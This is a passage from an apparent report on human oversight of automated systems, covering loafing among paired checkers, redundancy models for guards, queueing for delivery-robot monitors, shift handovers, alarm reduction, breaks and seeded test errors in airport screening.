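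First inspectors spent 8.9 seconds on each image and second inspectors 7.0, a significant difference. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not reliably different from either group's time. First inspectors may have worked harder because they knew someone would see their marks. Second inspectors had learned that their partner rarely missed anything, so a full search would have seemed unlikely to add much.

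Visible marks also draw the second inspector's attention to what the first one flagged. The second inspector can raise the hit rate only by finding errors that the first one missed, and those errors have no marks. If the second inspector concentrates on the marked places, the two inspectors' misses will overlap more, which raises r in the formula.

In the final quarter, when the marks disappeared, second inspectors found 34 percent of the targets, compared with 36 percent for people working alone and 44 percent for first inspectors. These differences could all be due to chance. When Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors, pairs found 67 percent. Second inspectors raised 0.4 false alarms on average, compared with 3.8 for first inspectors.

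The 67 percent combines the results of first and second inspectors who never worked as real pairs. The second inspectors saw scripted marks instead of the first inspectors' real ones. If they had seen the real marks, they would have learned early on that their partner missed more than half of the targets. They might then have searched harder, as people sometimes do to make up for a weak colleague. In a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs, which Cymek describes, people spent less time checking a document and missed more errors when they checked it after a highly reliable person, but not when they checked it after a less reliable one.

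People can find fewer defects when a machine has checked first, just as they can when a reliable colleague has. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 students to find defects in images of circuit boards. Half of the students worked alone, and the others checked boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and missed five near the end. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

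The students who worked with the robot still examined almost all of each board and took their time, but the researchers suspect that they paid less attention. An employer who tracks how much of a document its reviewers open, or how long they spend on it, could therefore miss this kind of loafing. Assuming the students accepted all of the robot's correct marks, they and the robot together still found about 94 of the 96 defects.

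The safest arrangement for two human checkers is probably to hide the first person's verdict until the second has recorded one. They can compare verdicts afterwards and learn from disagreements. This takes longer than having the second person confirm the first person's marks, and it may produce more false alarms. Cymek suggests showing the partner's marks when training new screeners, provided the partner is good but fallible, because the trainee then learns that a second look finds things the partner missed.

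### From students to staff

Most participants in these studies were students or other volunteers from university pools. They worked in simulated plants or on artificial images for a single session of about an hour or less. Their partners were usually strangers behind a partition, and in the 2016 experiment they were not allowed to talk. The main exception is the study of professional aircrews, which also found that automation bias persisted in crews.

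Two people checking the same thing may do better or worse in a workplace than in the experiments. Two people in the same control room or vehicle, as in Uber's early test cars, can see whether the other is paying attention. But Cymek suggests that loafing could be greater outside the laboratory, where people feel less observed. Colleagues who have trusted each other for years may check each other less than strangers do. None of the experiments tested people late in a night shift, when the temptation to leave the work to a partner is presumably strongest.

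Managers can therefore reasonably plan for a loss of a quarter when two people watch at once and only the team's result counts. That figure is too pessimistic for blinded checks done in sequence, where neither set of experiments found any loafing.

### Larger crews

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding people can make a system less reliable. He was writing about guards at American nuclear sites, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led experts to call for more of them. His model of shirking, or loafing, applies equally well to checkers.

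Sagan assumed that one guard is 75 percent effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that it is more plausible to multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard. If the members of the crew otherwise fail independently, the two assumptions give very different results:

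| Crew size | No loafing | Each loses 15 points per added person | Each multiplied by 0.85 per added person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | over 99% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | over 99% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | over 99% | 0% | 91% |

In Sagan's version, the crew performs best with two people and is useless with six. In Bunn's, performance levels off at about 92 percent and then declines slowly. The collapse in Sagan's version therefore comes from subtracting points instead of multiplying, and no experiment supports that choice. Bunn notes that there were no public data on how strong these effects are. The Berlin experiments tested only pairs, so they don't show what a third or fourth person would do. In both versions, nearly all of the gain comes from the first one or two additional people.

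Sagan gave two other reasons for caution. One is the common-mode error, a single fault that disables every component. His example is an aircraft engine that catches fire and destroys the others, so each added engine also adds a chance of disaster. In Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, a computer simulation based on Sagan's ideas, common-mode errors made security fall as guards were added, because an attacker had more chances to infiltrate them. Shirking only made the system less efficient and worsened the effect of common-mode errors. Because the simulation is built on Sagan's assumptions, it cannot test them.

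The danger is smaller for checkers. If the rule is to act when anyone reports an error, an extra checker cannot cancel a colleague's report, but can still discourage the colleague from looking. A cause that affects both checkers is more likely to make them both miss the same error.

NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because engineers had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed the craft. Don Norman, a specialist in design psychology, suggests in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault. He may be right, but one crash is not enough evidence. The reviewers may equally have relied on the same documents or assumed that the same test had been done. If so, a smaller group would have missed the fault too.

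Sagan's final reason is overcompensation, which means taking more risk because a backup exists. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes him applying it to the space shuttle Challenger. The managers who approved its launch in 1986 knew that cold might impair a rubber seal in the booster rocket, but they trusted a second seal behind it, and the cold impaired both. Historians have offered other explanations of the decision, including pressure to launch and a culture that had come to accept the risk. Still, a company could easily make the same mistake by giving an AI agent more dangerous permissions because two people now approve its actions.

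### Two readers for each mammogram

Double reading of mammograms is the best-known test of redundant checking in real work, and its results are mixed. Cymek's short review cites studies from the 1990s in which two readers found slightly more cancers than one, and another that found no difference. In a study from 2000, a higher false-alarm rate outweighed the increase in detected cancers. In a Dutch study from 2015, blinded second readings led to marginally more detected cancers than unblinded ones, and slightly more false alarms.

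None of these studies measured the readers' effort or compared first readers with second readers, so they cannot show whether loafing reduced the benefit. There is also a simpler reason why the benefit might be small. Subtracting the pair's miss rate from one person's gives

gain in hit rate = (1 − r) × m(1 − m)

This is largest when one person misses half of the errors, which is close to what happened in the letter-search experiments. If misses are independent, the second person then adds 25 percentage points. If one person already catches 90 percent, the second adds at most 9 points, and only 4.5 if r is 0.5. (Screening readers' true hit rates vary, so 90 percent is only an illustration.)

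A gain that small is hard to measure. If four in every 1,000 women have cancer, a gain of 4.5 percentage points means one extra cancer found for about every 5,600 second readings. In a study of 10,000 women, double reading would find fewer than two extra cancers on average, and chance could easily hide or exaggerate that difference, so it is not surprising that the studies disagree. Their disagreement does not mean that double reading is pointless, since finding one cancer early may well be worth 5,600 readings.

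### What a second check costs

The same calculation works for any job. Suppose that one case in a hundred is an error and that each person catches 70 percent of errors. The first checker finds one error for every 143 cases. If r is 0.5, the second checker finds one more for about every 950 cases, because the first checker has already caught most of the errors and the remaining ones are harder to catch. If each check costs a dollar of a person's time, the first check pays when catching an error saves more than $143, and the second only when it saves more than about $950. These figures leave out the cost of false alarms.

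As with approvals for AI agents, a manager can limit the extra work by reserving the second check for actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. Double-checking everything by giving each reviewer twice as many cases makes less sense, because the faster pace may cause reviewers to miss more problems than the second check catches.

Bunn warns that an employer may add guards by making the existing ones work longer, which leaves them overtired, or by hiring in a hurry and cutting training. He cites interviews with guards as evidence that both happened at some American nuclear power plants after 2001. If longer shifts lower each checker's hit rate from 70 to 60 percent, and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, the pair catches 72 percent, only two points more than one rested person.

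## Deciding whether to divide the work among more operators

A second operator can take over part of the work instead of rechecking what the first has checked. The manager then has to choose between fixed parts and a shared pool. With fixed parts, each operator has their own machines, as air traffic controllers have their own sectors. With a shared pool, whoever is free handles the next machine that needs attention, as in a call centre.

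Assigning each operator a fixed set of machines keeps the set small, so the operator can remember what a machine was doing ten minutes ago. But no one follows the whole system, and one operator may be overloaded while another has nothing to do. Sharing all the machines among the operators spreads the work more evenly, but everyone has to be ready to deal with any machine, including ones they have not looked at for an hour.

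### Two monitors and one queue

In the delivery-robot example, a monitor with 32 robots has a utilisation of 80 percent, and requests wait four minutes on average. If the company doubles its fleet to 64 and gives a second monitor a separate list of 32, the wait stays at four minutes. If the two monitors share all 64, it falls to about 1.8 minutes. With the same assumptions as for one monitor, the formula for two who share a queue is

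average wait = handling time × u² / (1 − u²)

where u is each monitor's utilisation. With separate lists, 80 percent of requests find the monitor busy, and those requests wait five minutes on average. In the pool, 71 percent find both monitors busy, and those wait only 2.5 minutes. Most of the gain comes from having two people work through the queue.

The gain disappears if monitors are slower with robots they don't know. A monitor who has not been following a robot first has to work out where it is and what it has already tried. If this lengthens each intervention from 1 minute to 1.2, utilisation rises to 96 percent and the average wait to about 14 minutes. With 32 robots per monitor, making each intervention roughly 10 percent longer, or six seconds, cancels the benefit of sharing.

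| Robots per monitor | Average wait, separate lists | Average wait, pool | Average wait, pool with interventions 20% longer | Lengthening that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 minute | 0.3 minutes | 0.7 minutes | 31% |
| 28 | 2.3 minutes | 1 minute | 2.9 minutes | 17% |
| 32 | 4 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 14 minutes | 11% |
| 36 | 9 minutes | 4.3 minutes | grows without limit | 5% |

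A pool therefore saves the most time when monitors are very busy, which is also when a little unfamiliarity adds the most delay. The longest waits in the table are too high, because a robot that has stopped for help sends no new requests. Correcting for this with 32 robots per monitor gives an average wait of 2.3 minutes with separate lists, 1.2 in a pool, and 2.8 in a pool with slower interventions. In that case, sharing stops saving time once interventions take about 15 percent longer.

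Hiring a second monitor without adding robots shortens waits much more than switching from separate lists to a shared pool. If two monitors each had a list of 16 robots, requests would wait about 40 seconds on average. Sharing all 32 robots would shorten the wait by only another half a minute.

Pools are most useful when problems are concentrated in one area. If the mobile network fails in one half of the city and stops 32 robots together, one monitor working alone reaches the last robot after 31 minutes. Two monitors reach it after 15 minutes, or 18 if each intervention takes 1.2 minutes. This suggests a compromise in which monitors have their own robots but help with a colleague's when none of their own are waiting. If a quarter of requests went to the less familiar person, the average intervention would take 1.05 minutes and the simple formula would give an average wait of about 2.5 minutes.

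### Errors that never join the queue

Monitors catch unreported errors only by looking at the robots. A monitor with 32 robots, looking at each for two seconds between requests, takes about 5.3 minutes to check all 32. If two monitors share a pool of 64, each takes about 10.7 minutes to check them all. The total number of looks is the same, but unless the two coordinate, they will sometimes check one robot in quick succession and neglect another.

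An error that stays visible for 5.3 minutes always gets one look under fixed parts. In the pool, it has a 25 percent chance of no look, a 50 percent chance of one and a 25 percent chance of two. If each look catches 70 percent of errors and the two people miss errors independently, they catch 70 percent of these errors under fixed parts and 58 percent in the pool.

The pool may do better for errors that last twice as long. Each robot then gets two looks during an error under either arrangement, but with fixed parts the same person makes both and may misjudge the robot the same way twice. Two different people could catch as many as 91 percent of these errors, provided that neither relies on the other to look. Wang, Lewis and Chien (2010), in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, call this the redundant observer advantage.

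### What each person needs to know

Endsley also defined situation awareness for groups. Team situation awareness is the degree to which each member knows what they need to know for their own job. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members who need the same information understand it the same way.

Two operators who monitor separate robots need to share fairly little information. Both should know if a street has closed, if the network is failing, or who is dealing with a robot near the boundary between their areas. If they monitor the robots as a shared pool, both may need to know nearly everything about every robot. They can also agree and still be wrong, for example if both believe that a closed street is open.

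A researcher can measure both kinds with Endsley's freeze method, questioning each person separately. If each person answers 80 percent of the questions correctly, independently of the other, both will know the answer to 64 percent of the questions, and at least one will know it for 96 percent. The 96 percent figure can overstate how well informed the pair is in practice, because a monitor about to send a robot down a closed street benefits from a colleague's knowledge of the closure only if the colleague mentions it.

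### Twenty-four robots and two people

*Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, 2012) reports the most direct comparison of the two arrangements. Each of 24 pairs of people used 24 simulated robots to search a damaged building for victims. In some pairs, each person had 12 robots and could not see video from the partner's. In the others, both people saw video from all 24 and could take over any robot that the partner was not using. The robots explored by themselves, while the participants watched the video, marked victims on a map and sometimes steered. Each pair completed three 25-minute sessions, which differed in how the software prompted participants to move on after 30 seconds with one robot.

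The two arrangements did not differ significantly in how many victims were found, how many were missed after appearing on camera, or how long it took somebody to mark a victim who had appeared. The number of victims was fixed, so a pair that worked faster could run out of easy ones to find, and the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

People who shared the robots did rate their workload lower, most clearly for effort and frustration. This was mainly because the more heavily loaded member of each pair had an easier time, as the pair's average did not differ reliably. The two members' victim counts also differed more when they shared the robots, so the stronger partner probably took on more of the work. *Modeling teamwork in supervisory control of multiple robots* reports that a computer model of the same kind of experiment improved significantly when it included this "backup"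 behaviour.

Pairs who shared a pool of robots talked for about 178 seconds per session, compared with 53 seconds for pairs with separate robots, although some pairs did not talk at all. Pairs who shared also deleted more of their own marks (8.3 compared with 6.0), partly because both people could mark the same victim, but this difference could be due to chance.

Earlier experiments with a similar simulation do not settle whether operators do better with their own robots or a shared pool. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) found that pairs who divided the robots between them searched slightly more ground than pairs who shared them, but found no more victims. Some researchers have cited a later experiment, which added robots that planned their own routes, as showing that people do better with their own robots. But in the abstract of *Teams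 for Teams*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010) call the effects of team organisation "equivocal".

Wang, Lewis and Chien looked more closely at the 30 pairs in that experiment who shared a pool of robots. Nobody told these pairs how to organise themselves. Eleven controlled all the robots jointly, 12 divided them up, and seven mixed the two approaches. The pairs with joint control found more victims and placed them more accurately on the map, but they also failed to mark more victims who appeared on camera.

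Much of this difference may come from the robots. Eight of the 11 joint pairs had robots that planned their own routes, compared with three of the 12 pairs that divided the robots between them. Pairs with self-planning robots found 15.9 victims on average, and pairs who planned routes by hand found 12.3. The joint pairs would therefore have found about 1.7 more victims on average even if organisation had no effect. In an analysis that accounted for the type of robot, organisation still affected the number of victims found per area searched. However, the pairs chose their own approach, and people who cooperate well may be more likely to choose joint control.

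The number of misses is more worrying, because victims passed out of view unmarked about 70 times per session with self-planning robots, compared with 43 times when people planned the routes. The self-planning robots covered more ground, so more victims came into view and the pair had more to miss. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, likewise conclude that automated route planning improved performance but may have weakened situation awareness. A company that counts only the problems its monitors find could mistake this result for better monitoring.

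### One person or two

None of those experiments tested whether two people do better than one. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs, nine of them married couples. Half of each group had six simulated robots that searched buildings for bombs. The other half had those six and eight more that swept the surrounding ground for mines. The comparison covers 20 minutes of work.

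With 14 robots, people working alone found 28 mines on average and pairs found 30.5, so doubling the staff added about 9 percent. The easy mines were near the building entrances and the remaining ones took much longer to find, so a second person evidently adds little when little easy work is left. With only the bomb robots, people working alone found 5 bombs and pairs found about 7.1.

The second person did relieve the first. In the larger task, each member of a pair answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone did, and reported 27 percent less time pressure. The researchers counted the answers to measure spare capacity. The count doesn't show whether people in pairs had a more accurate picture of the site.

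Many of the pairs specialised without being told to. The member who found more mines averaged 26, nearly as many as a person working alone, and the other averaged about four. Pairs with a bigger difference in how many mine robots each member controlled found more mines. Whetten and colleagues take this as evidence for specialising, but there were only eight such pairs, and a pair that hardly used its mine robots would have a small difference and also find few mines.

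### Fixed roles and free sharing with real robots

Specialising can leave one operator with too little to do. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019), 14 pairs of people used tablets to direct eight real robots, which had to push two objects into position. In one trial, one person could only direct the robots to move an object to roughly the right place, and the other could only steer individual robots to position it exactly. In the other trial, each person could do both.

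With fixed roles, the person in charge of transport was much less active than their partner and became easily distracted. With free sharing, both people were about equally active, and whoever finished first often helped the other. The median completion time was 7.9 minutes with free sharing and 10.6 minutes with fixed roles, but the difference was not statistically significant. The fixed roles also restricted which controls each person could use, so the trial does not isolate the effect of dividing the work.

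Patel and Pinciroli conclude that free sharing kept people more aware of the situation, based on a questionnaire in which participants compared the two trials. Most of the items were about how complex or changeable the situation was, or how much attention it took. The transport operators rated free sharing higher on all of these, which is good evidence that they were busier and more engaged. The evidence that they knew more is weak, because only two items came close to measuring understanding, and on those the transport operators reported having slightly more information but feeling less familiar with the situation.

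*Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of whether communication between operators makes a difference. Eighteen students worked in pairs with nine real robots, and each pair played four games of up to eight minutes. They could talk and gesture in one game, see each other's actions on their tablets in another, do both in a third, and do neither in the fourth.

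| Measure | Result across the four ways of communicating |
|---|---|
| Self-rated quantity and quality of information | Highest with both kinds of communication, lowest with neither |
| Self-rated understanding of the partner's actions | Highest with both, lowest with neither |
| Self-rated understanding of what the robots were doing | No significant difference |
| Self-rated workload | No significant difference |
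| Points scored | No significant difference |

The students felt that communication helped them understand each other but not the robots. A monitor needs to understand the machine to catch its errors, so good communication between colleagues may be a poor sign of good monitoring. With nine pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The pairs' scores also improved with practice over successive games, which may have hidden differences in performance.

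### The costs of coordination

People who share work have to spend some time keeping one another informed. In the 2012 experiment, pairs who shared a pool of robots talked for about two minutes longer per session than pairs with separate robots, an extra 8 percent of the session. If talking took the same share of time away from the 64 delivery robots, the average wait in the pool would rise from 1.8 minutes to about 3.2. This estimate is probably too high, because people can often talk while they work. But the time spent talking can grow quickly with the size of the group, because two monitors form one pair, four form six and eight form 28.

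Monitors who work on separate parts need to talk less, but if two monitors divide a city by area, they have to hand over each robot that crosses the boundary. Suppose that 16 of the 64 robots cross every hour and that each transfer takes 15 seconds of both monitors' time. Transfers then take up four minutes of each monitor's hour, which raises utilisation from 80 to about 86 percent and the average wait from four minutes to six. Dividing the robots by number instead of by area avoids the transfers, but both monitors then have to know every street.

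Dividing the work can also lead operators to miss problems where their responsibilities meet. In April 1994, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, while a radar plane was monitoring the area. One controller on the plane was responsible for aircraft travelling to and from the no-fly zone, and another for aircraft inside it. The helicopters had entered the zone but were still on the first controller's radio frequency, and neither controller warned the fighters. The fighter pilots also misidentified the helicopters, so the division of responsibility was only part of the cause. A company can reduce this danger by keeping one operator responsible for a machine until another explicitly accepts it.

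A change of shift creates a similar gap, since the person who knows what happened goes home. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The leak that followed caught fire, and 167 people died. Better handovers seem to help. Amy Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23 percent after nine hospitals trained junior doctors to hand over patients in a standard way, although other changes over the same period could have contributed.

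Handovers take paid time. The 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's operators needed would be 3 to 6 percent of an eight-hour shift. If two monitors share a pool and change shifts at different times, one of them always knows the recent history. If each has a fixed part of the work, the incoming monitor depends on the notes and a conversation with the outgoing monitor, who wants to leave.

Software could also move work between people during a shift. In *Adaptive Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams for Independent and Homogeneous Tasks*, Mina, Kannan and colleagues (2020) propose basing this on measurements of the operators' condition, such as stress, and of the robots' condition and performance. They warn that a sudden change can overwhelm people or catch them off guard, so their software adjusts the workload in steps.

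Moving work away from a tired monitor, even gradually, does not help if the other monitor has no room for it, whether a manager or a computer makes the decision. If one of the two monitors scored half marks for condition and everything else was perfect, the proposed formula would cut that monitor's share of the 64 robots from 32 to about 19. The colleague would then have 45, but 40 would already take up all of one person's time.

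### Whether more people restore situation awareness

Adding people can shorten response times and probably helps them catch more errors, but these experiments do not show that it restores situation awareness.

The case for adding operators is strongest for response time. If two people split the machines evenly, each has a smaller span, and telemetry technicians and drone pilots responded faster with smaller spans. Queueing theory also predicts shorter waits, provided that coordination and unfamiliarity don't take up the time saved. But if the number of machines grows as fast as the staff, each person's span stays the same, and only sharing the queue can shorten the wait.

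The best evidence that dividing the work improves detection comes from experiments that varied how much one person had to monitor. Judging by the British camera experiment, two guards who split nine screens might catch about 70 percent of targets, compared with 53 percent for one guard. That estimate assumes that each target can be recognised on a single screen. If an error is visible only when someone compares screens assigned to different guards, each guard may see half of the evidence and both may miss the error.

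The effect of dividing the work on situation awareness is the least certain. A monitor with fewer machines can probably follow each of them better, but will know less about the rest of the operation. When two monitors share a pool of machines, both can see everything but may follow nothing closely. The robot experiments relied on people's ratings of their own awareness, or on workload and performance, none of which shows whether they knew the true state of the robots. Richard and colleagues warn that military planners cannot assume human oversight just because an operator is present, and the same caution applies when there are two operators.

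To test whether dividing the work among more operators helps, researchers would have to increase the number of machines and operators together, for example by comparing one person with 16 machines, two with 32 and four with 64. The number of events per machine would have to stay the same. In some teams each operator would have a fixed set of machines, while in others the operators would share them all. The researchers would use the freeze method, pausing the task to ask each person about their own machines, their colleagues' machines and the operation as a whole. They would also include errors that trigger no alert, and run the test for a full shift with a handover at the end.

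None of the experiments described here did this. Whetten and colleagues came closest, since they varied both the number of people and the number of robots, but their comparison lasted only 20 minutes and included no direct test of awareness. In 2018, Rorie and colleagues at NASA still listed sharing drones between control stations as future work. One likely obstacle is the amount of participants' time needed. The test sessions with 24 pairs in the 2012 experiment took 60 hours, while testing just one arrangement with 20 teams of four working eight-hour shifts would take 640 hours.

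## Setting shifts and alerts, and testing whether errors are caught

Hiring more monitors is expensive, and the experiments with pairs suggest that an extra person often adds less than a manager expects, so it makes sense to try cheaper remedies first. A manager can give monitors less to look at, limit how long they watch, give them breaks and other tasks, and move work between them and the software. To know whether these changes help, the manager has to measure how many errors the monitors catch.

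### Cutting what needs watching

Removing needless alerts frees the monitor's time and makes the remaining alerts more believable. In the delivery-robot example, suppose a quarter of the requests from 32 robots don't need a person. If the company stops sending those requests, the monitor's utilisation falls from 80 to 60 percent and the average wait falls from four minutes to a minute and a half.

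Heart monitors in hospitals sound so many alarms that staff stop responding. Fewer than 10 percent of the alerts matter immediately, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives*. In 2014, Deborah Whalen and colleagues reported that a cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center had cut its audible alarms by 89 percent, mainly by changing the default heart-rate limits and removing alarms that stopped by themselves. They found no patients harmed by a missed alarm, but a short trial on one ward includes few emergencies, so they could have overlooked a small rise in misses.

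Before removing a type of alert, a manager should check a random sample of past alerts of that type. If none of 300 sampled alerts flagged a real error, the manager can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 100 such alerts flag one. That rate may be too high, since removing 10,000 alerts a month could mean missing nearly 100 real errors.

The software can also combine alerts that have the same cause. When the mobile network fails and stops 20 robots, the monitor can read one notice instead of opening 20 requests. But if another robot stopped in the same minute because it hit someone, a system that groups alerts only by time would hide that alert among the rest.

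EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems used in process plants, gives about one alarm every ten minutes as an acceptable average for one operator in normal running. A monitor who reviews 336 alerts in a shift, as in the earlier calculation, gets seven every ten minutes. The plant figure is too strict for someone who only reviews alerts, because plant operators also have a process to run. But a sevenfold difference is a good reason to test such a workload before relying on it.

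### The Cleveland Clinic's central unit

In March 2014 the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, began monitoring heart patients outside intensive care from a single off-site room. Technicians there covered the main campus and three regional hospitals day and night. The clinic also began requiring doctors to give a standard reason for putting a patient on a monitor, and the number of low-risk patients monitored each week fell by 15.5 percent.

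Over the first 13 months, emergency teams went to 979 patients whose heart rhythm or rate had changed within the previous hour. The technicians had detected the problem and correctly notified staff in 772 of these cases, or 79 percent. This is a rare example of a hit rate from real monitoring. But Cleveland Clinic gives no matching figure for the old arrangement, so it is unclear whether the central unit improved detection.

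Cardiac arrests fell from 126 in the 13 months before the change to 122 in the 13 months after. Chance could easily produce a difference of 15 or more between two such counts, so a real rise or fall of up to about 20 percent could have gone undetected. The result suggests that monitoring fewer low-risk patients did no great harm, but it doesn't show that the new system prevented arrests.

The clinic also highlights 27 patients who had a cardiac arrest after technicians warned the emergency team directly. Staff resuscitated 25 of them, or 93 percent, which the clinic compares with a national survival rate of about 24 percent. These figures measure different things, because a resuscitated patient may still die in hospital. The 27 were also a selected group, since a team was already on its way.

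Because the clinic changed several things at once, no one can tell how much each change contributed. The monitoring unit's location could even have slowed responses, since the three-hospital simulation study found faster responses when the monitoring station was on the same ward. The unit still sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units, or about 17 per unit per day. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* attributes around 42 percent of them to problems such as detached leads and lost signals. These problems need fixing because a patient with a loose lead is unmonitored, but a hospital could send those notifications to an assistant and keep the nurse's phone for emergencies.

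### Time limits, breaks and rotation

The EU lets airport staff examine X-ray images of cabin bags for only 20 minutes at a time. They then take a ten-minute break or rotate to another job, such as searching bags by hand. Buser (2023) suggests in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that the limit probably comes from laboratory vigilance experiments. Buser tested longer sessions with professional screeners.

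In the laboratory, 71 screeners examined images for an hour on each of two occasions. One group took ten minutes off after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Breaks made no difference to detection, which did not decline over the hour in either group, but people without breaks reported more distress. At least one image in eight contained a threat, a far higher rate than at a real checkpoint, which may have kept the screeners unusually alert.

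Buser then ran a four-month study at an airport. Twenty-two screeners worked in a quiet remote room for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The longer sessions covered about 250,000 images, including more than 6,000 with fake threats. Buser reports that the hit rate declined over a session only when screeners checked many images per minute. (The coefficient printed for this effect has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake.) Screeners could stop when they felt tired and did so after 35 minutes on average. Those still working at 50 minutes were probably the ones coping best, which would hide some of the decline. Buser recommends considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

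Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez found a similar pattern in airport records in 2016. In sessions of up to 30 minutes, the hit rate fell by about two percentage points, and only when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, reports that the fall began after ten minutes and then steepened. These studies suggest that a manager with a busy watch should try slowing the pace before shortening the sessions.

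Who is watching may also matter more than how long they watch. In Buser's airport study, time on task, pace, date and time of day together explained 1.8 percent of the variation in hits, while differences between screeners explained 9.9 percent.

Breaks also require more staff. One screen needs 1.5 people if each works 20 minutes and rests for 10, or 1.25 if each works 40 and rests for 10. Rotating people to other useful work avoids the need for extra staff, but switching to another screen may give them little rest. Frequent rotation suits bag screening because each bag is a new case, but someone monitoring 12 robots has to tell the next person what each one is doing at every change. If that takes three minutes, the handover takes up 15 percent of a 20-minute turn.

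Naps can help monitors who are short of sleep. In 1994, Mark Rosekind and colleagues at NASA reported on pilots who had 40 minutes to nap in their seats during long flights. These pilots slept for about 26 minutes on average and were more alert towards the end of the flight than those who did not nap. People are often groggy just after waking, so a colleague has to keep watch until that passes.

The evidence for other aids is weaker. Al-Shargie and colleagues reviewed aids including drugs, music, video games and weak electrical stimulation of the brain, and found contradictory results. Stimulation improved detection in a simulated air traffic control task in one experiment but worsened performance in another. More usefully for an employer, they cite studies in which feedback on performance improved detection, and the gain lasted into a later session without feedback.

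### Moving work between the monitor and the machine

A monitor with too little to do may benefit from doing some of the automated work by hand. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people watch an automated engine display while they did two manual tasks. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at catching the automation's failures. Some participants then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had used automation throughout.

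A delivery company could copy this by having each monitor steer a robot for ten minutes in the middle of a quiet shift. A monitor who is steering can't watch the other robots, so a colleague has to watch them. The remedy can't be used with machines that do things no person could do by hand.

When the person monitoring is overloaded, software can take on more of the work. Aich and colleagues describe two air traffic control simulations, with 12 and 14 participants, in which software changed the level of automation in response to controllers' brain activity. The main result they list for the larger simulation is a rise in a vigilance score from 0.42 to 0.51. This score measures the controllers' state, so it does not show whether they missed fewer conflicts between aircraft.

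Systems like these also have to distinguish overload from boredom, which Aich and colleagues say current ones do not do reliably. A system that mistakes a bored controller for an overloaded one would take away more work and make the boredom worse. Even when a system correctly detects that someone reviewing an AI agent's actions is tired, more errors may get through if it sends the reviewer fewer requests and the software approves the rest. Slowing the agent down or holding its riskier actions until someone rested is available would be safer.

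### Whether fatigue detectors predict misses

Most of the 20 software models reviewed by Aich and colleagues classify a controller's workload, fatigue or vigilance, which is only indirect evidence of how many errors the controller will miss.

One model predicted detection failures from the eye movements of 26 people, and about 80 percent of its warnings were correct. But the experimenters had set out to induce such failures, which are presumably much rarer in ordinary work, so a smaller share of warnings would probably be correct there. Suppose a detector recognises 80 percent of lapses and wrongly flags 20 percent of normal moments. If half of all moments are lapses, 80 percent of its warnings are correct, but that share falls to 17 percent if only one moment in 20 is a lapse.

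Accuracy can also fall when the software judges new people, and it dropped markedly in one study of 36 participants that tested for this. Aich and colleagues recommend that a system for live use should have been tested on new people and during real shifts, that its sensitivity and false-alarm rate should be reported, and that each warning should have a defined response. No study in their review met all of these conditions.

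There is some evidence that these tools can detect tiredness, but very little that they can predict missed errors at work. An employer who wants to try one can plant known errors in the work and compare the share staff catch when the tool gives a warning with the share they catch when it doesn't. If the two are about the same, the tool doesn't help in deciding when to relieve someone. The employer also needs the staff's consent and rules for handling data about their bodies.

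### When to add staff

Hiring makes more sense after the manager knows how much necessary work remains. In the robot example, removing the needless requests cuts the average wait to 90 seconds, and splitting the remaining work between two people would cut it to about 26 seconds. Whether saving that additional minute is worth a second salary depends on how much harm a robot can do while it waits.

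A team clearly needs more people when the remaining work exceeds what the current staff can do, or when nobody can cover breaks and emergencies. A manager who suspects that monitors are missing too many errors should measure how many they miss before and after hiring.

### How airports plant fake threats

Seeded errors are known errors that a manager places in the work to test whether monitors catch them. The psychologist Donald Broadbent noted in 1964 that people had often suggested adding artificial signals to the work of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports now do this routinely with threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag.

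Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Software added a fake to 2.9 percent of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examined the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff inspected the bag further. The system recorded each fake as a hit or a miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

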